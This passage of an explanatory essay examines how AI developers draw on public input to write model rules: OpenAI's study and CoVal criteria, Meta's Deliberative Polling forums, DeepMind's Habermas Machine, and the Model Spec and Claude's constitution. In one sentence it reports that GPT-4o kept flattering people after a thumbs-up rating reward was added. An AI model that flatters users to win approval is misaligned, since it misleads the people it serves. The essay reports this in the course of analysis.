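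One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new text allowed content for an unspecified or broad audience, regardless of topic, politician or party. Both versions prohibited exploiting the particular characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. OpenAI incorporated input from the study into the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

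OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support. Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI considered the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale too great. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions but needed more research and safeguards first.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the criteria that participants had written and rated. They released about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, along with a shorter version that usually keeps four compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

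### Meta's community forums

Meta runs its forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called Deliberative Polling. Organizers survey a sample of people, give them information, have them discuss proposals in small groups, and then survey them again. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered which principles should guide chatbots, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024).

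Surveying people before and after a deliberation shows whether their views changed. Before Meta's event, 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact, and Meta said more than half of participants thought so afterwards (*Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*). People may have become more positive because they learned more. But a company that sells AI benefits from that change, so it matters a great deal who chooses the speakers and writes the briefing materials.

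A later forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents. Meta's *Community forums* page lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. One question, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), was how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". The wording presupposes that agents should be proactive and personalized, which some participants might have wanted to dispute.

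Meta says it uses the findings to "inform product and policy decisions". It told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", though it was still working out how best to use this kind of input. OpenAI's study is easier to check because the company said which proposals it turned down and why.

### The Habermas Machine

Small-group discussions are expensive because they need people to lead them. Google DeepMind tested whether an AI could do some of this work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, 2024) describes the system, called the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to the GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, 5,700 people took part, all in Britain.

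Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a divisive issue, such as immigration, the minimum wage or universal childcare. The AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, then revised its draft after the members criticized it. The developers had trained the AI on earlier participants' judgments, using a reward model to help it find statements with high approval.

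Participants endorsed the AI's statements more strongly than those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. This suggests that the drafting and criticism, and not just exposure to other views, helped reduce the division.

The experiment was about politics and didn't produce rules for AI. A developer could use the same method to write some, but a system trained to maximize approval may learn to write statements that everyone can accept because they commit no one to anything. If one group wants an AI to mention noise rules and another doesn't, both might endorse "The AI should mention the law when appropriate", which wouldn't settle what the model should write to the neighbour.

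Later writers have questioned the method itself. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy behind the machine, and *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. People who write to a mediator may agree on a text without learning much about why the others disagreed. This may not matter if the purpose is only to get a usable rule, but it does if people are supposed to accept rules they voted against.

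### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

The documents that developers use are mostly their own work. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least five times since its 2025 study, including the revision that incorporated the participants' input. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the latest version, dated 29 October 2026, which now bases its guidance on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and caring about those affected. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, and other companies and users direct the model within them.

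Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks Anthropic staff and external reviewers. The 2023 constitution consisted of short principles, while the new one explains Anthropic's reasons at length. Anthropic hopes that a model that understands these reasons will behave better in situations no one foresaw (Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

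A written rule affects a model only if the developer turns it into something the model can learn from. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create artificial training data and to rank answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Neither company claims that its models always comply. OpenAI said in October that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was exploring new training methods (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

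Developers use both these documents and people's votes and ratings to define a good answer, and the two can conflict. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other training consistent with the document. In practice, ratings can outweigh a document. OpenAI had already published a Model Spec when it added a reward for thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, and the updated GPT-4o still flattered people.

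Documents probably have the most influence on honesty, safety and whose instructions count, and the least on style. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance from the October 2026 Spec, according to the release note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. On the same day, it updated one version of GPT-6 to be more concise and less flattering. Earlier that year, it said a change to the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback". The company still has to decide whether a note should be three sentences or a page, and ratings and votes may decide more of these details as the written rules become more general.

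### Who takes part and who decides

A random sample of 1,000 people would measure support for a rule to within about 3 percentage points, even though hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Leaving out certain groups is a larger problem than the small sample. OpenAI left out people who can't read English, and Huang and colleagues left out people who knew nothing about generative AI. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* also reports that several teams OpenAI had funded to experiment with public input found that public opinion could change from day to day.

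Developers also set the questions. OpenAI chose the prompts, Meta chose the topics, and Anthropic's researchers and their partners wrote the first statements and moderated the rest. They had practical reasons, since in pilots without example statements, many participants were confused and made suggestions outside the exercise's scope. Polis at least lets people raise points that the organizers hadn't thought of. But none of the three developers asked participants whether a company should release a model at all, or whether it should train on users' ratings. An independent organizer could set the questions, but would still need the developer's cooperation to test the answers on a model.

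Developers don't have to adopt what the public recommends. When the Collective Intelligence Project consulted 1,000 Americans about AI risks in June 2023, OpenAI agreed to "consider and respond to" the results (Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*). OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content shows why a company might not want to promise more. Participants had ranked answers to single prompts without being asked to consider the effects of millions of people receiving such content.

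That is a good reason not to follow the ranking automatically, but it is also a reason for deliberation. OpenAI could have explained the risk to the same people, let them discuss it and asked again. It also did not check its final proposals with participants, so it can't be sure that it adopted the changes they wanted. Requiring OpenAI to publish each recommendation with a reply would be a modest step, and it would let outsiders see how often the company accepts recommendations it didn't already agree with.

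### Agreeing on a rule but not on an answer

Almost everyone can agree that an AI should be respectful and still disagree about whether a firm note to a neighbour is respectful enough. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as being concise and being thorough.

Company documents have the same difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in hard cases. More detail can help. *C3AI* cites research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. But a longer document is harder for the public to debate. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility.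 The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* argues that Anthropic should have produced a version better suited to the public.

People may also endorse one thing as a rule and choose another in practice. The American participants supported clear and concise answers, while voters on Arena and compar:IA tend to vote for longer ones. These are different people, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone is inconsistent. Someone could also want short answers in general and still prefer a long one that contains something useful. If the two do conflict, the vote isn't obviously the better guide, because people sometimes choose against their own general preferences, as when someone who wants to eat less sugar takes a biscuit.

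Hitzig and colleagues tested how well criteria predict choices. They wrote new answers to 140 of the prompts, and 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, ranked them. When two answers had different scores on the participants' criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Criteria therefore describe a group's average taste fairly well but often fail to predict what one person will choose.

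Some of the criteria directly conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requested it, and another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context. The four-item version for that question includes neither, so a developer who trained on it would have consistent criteria but no guidance on the point people disagreed on.
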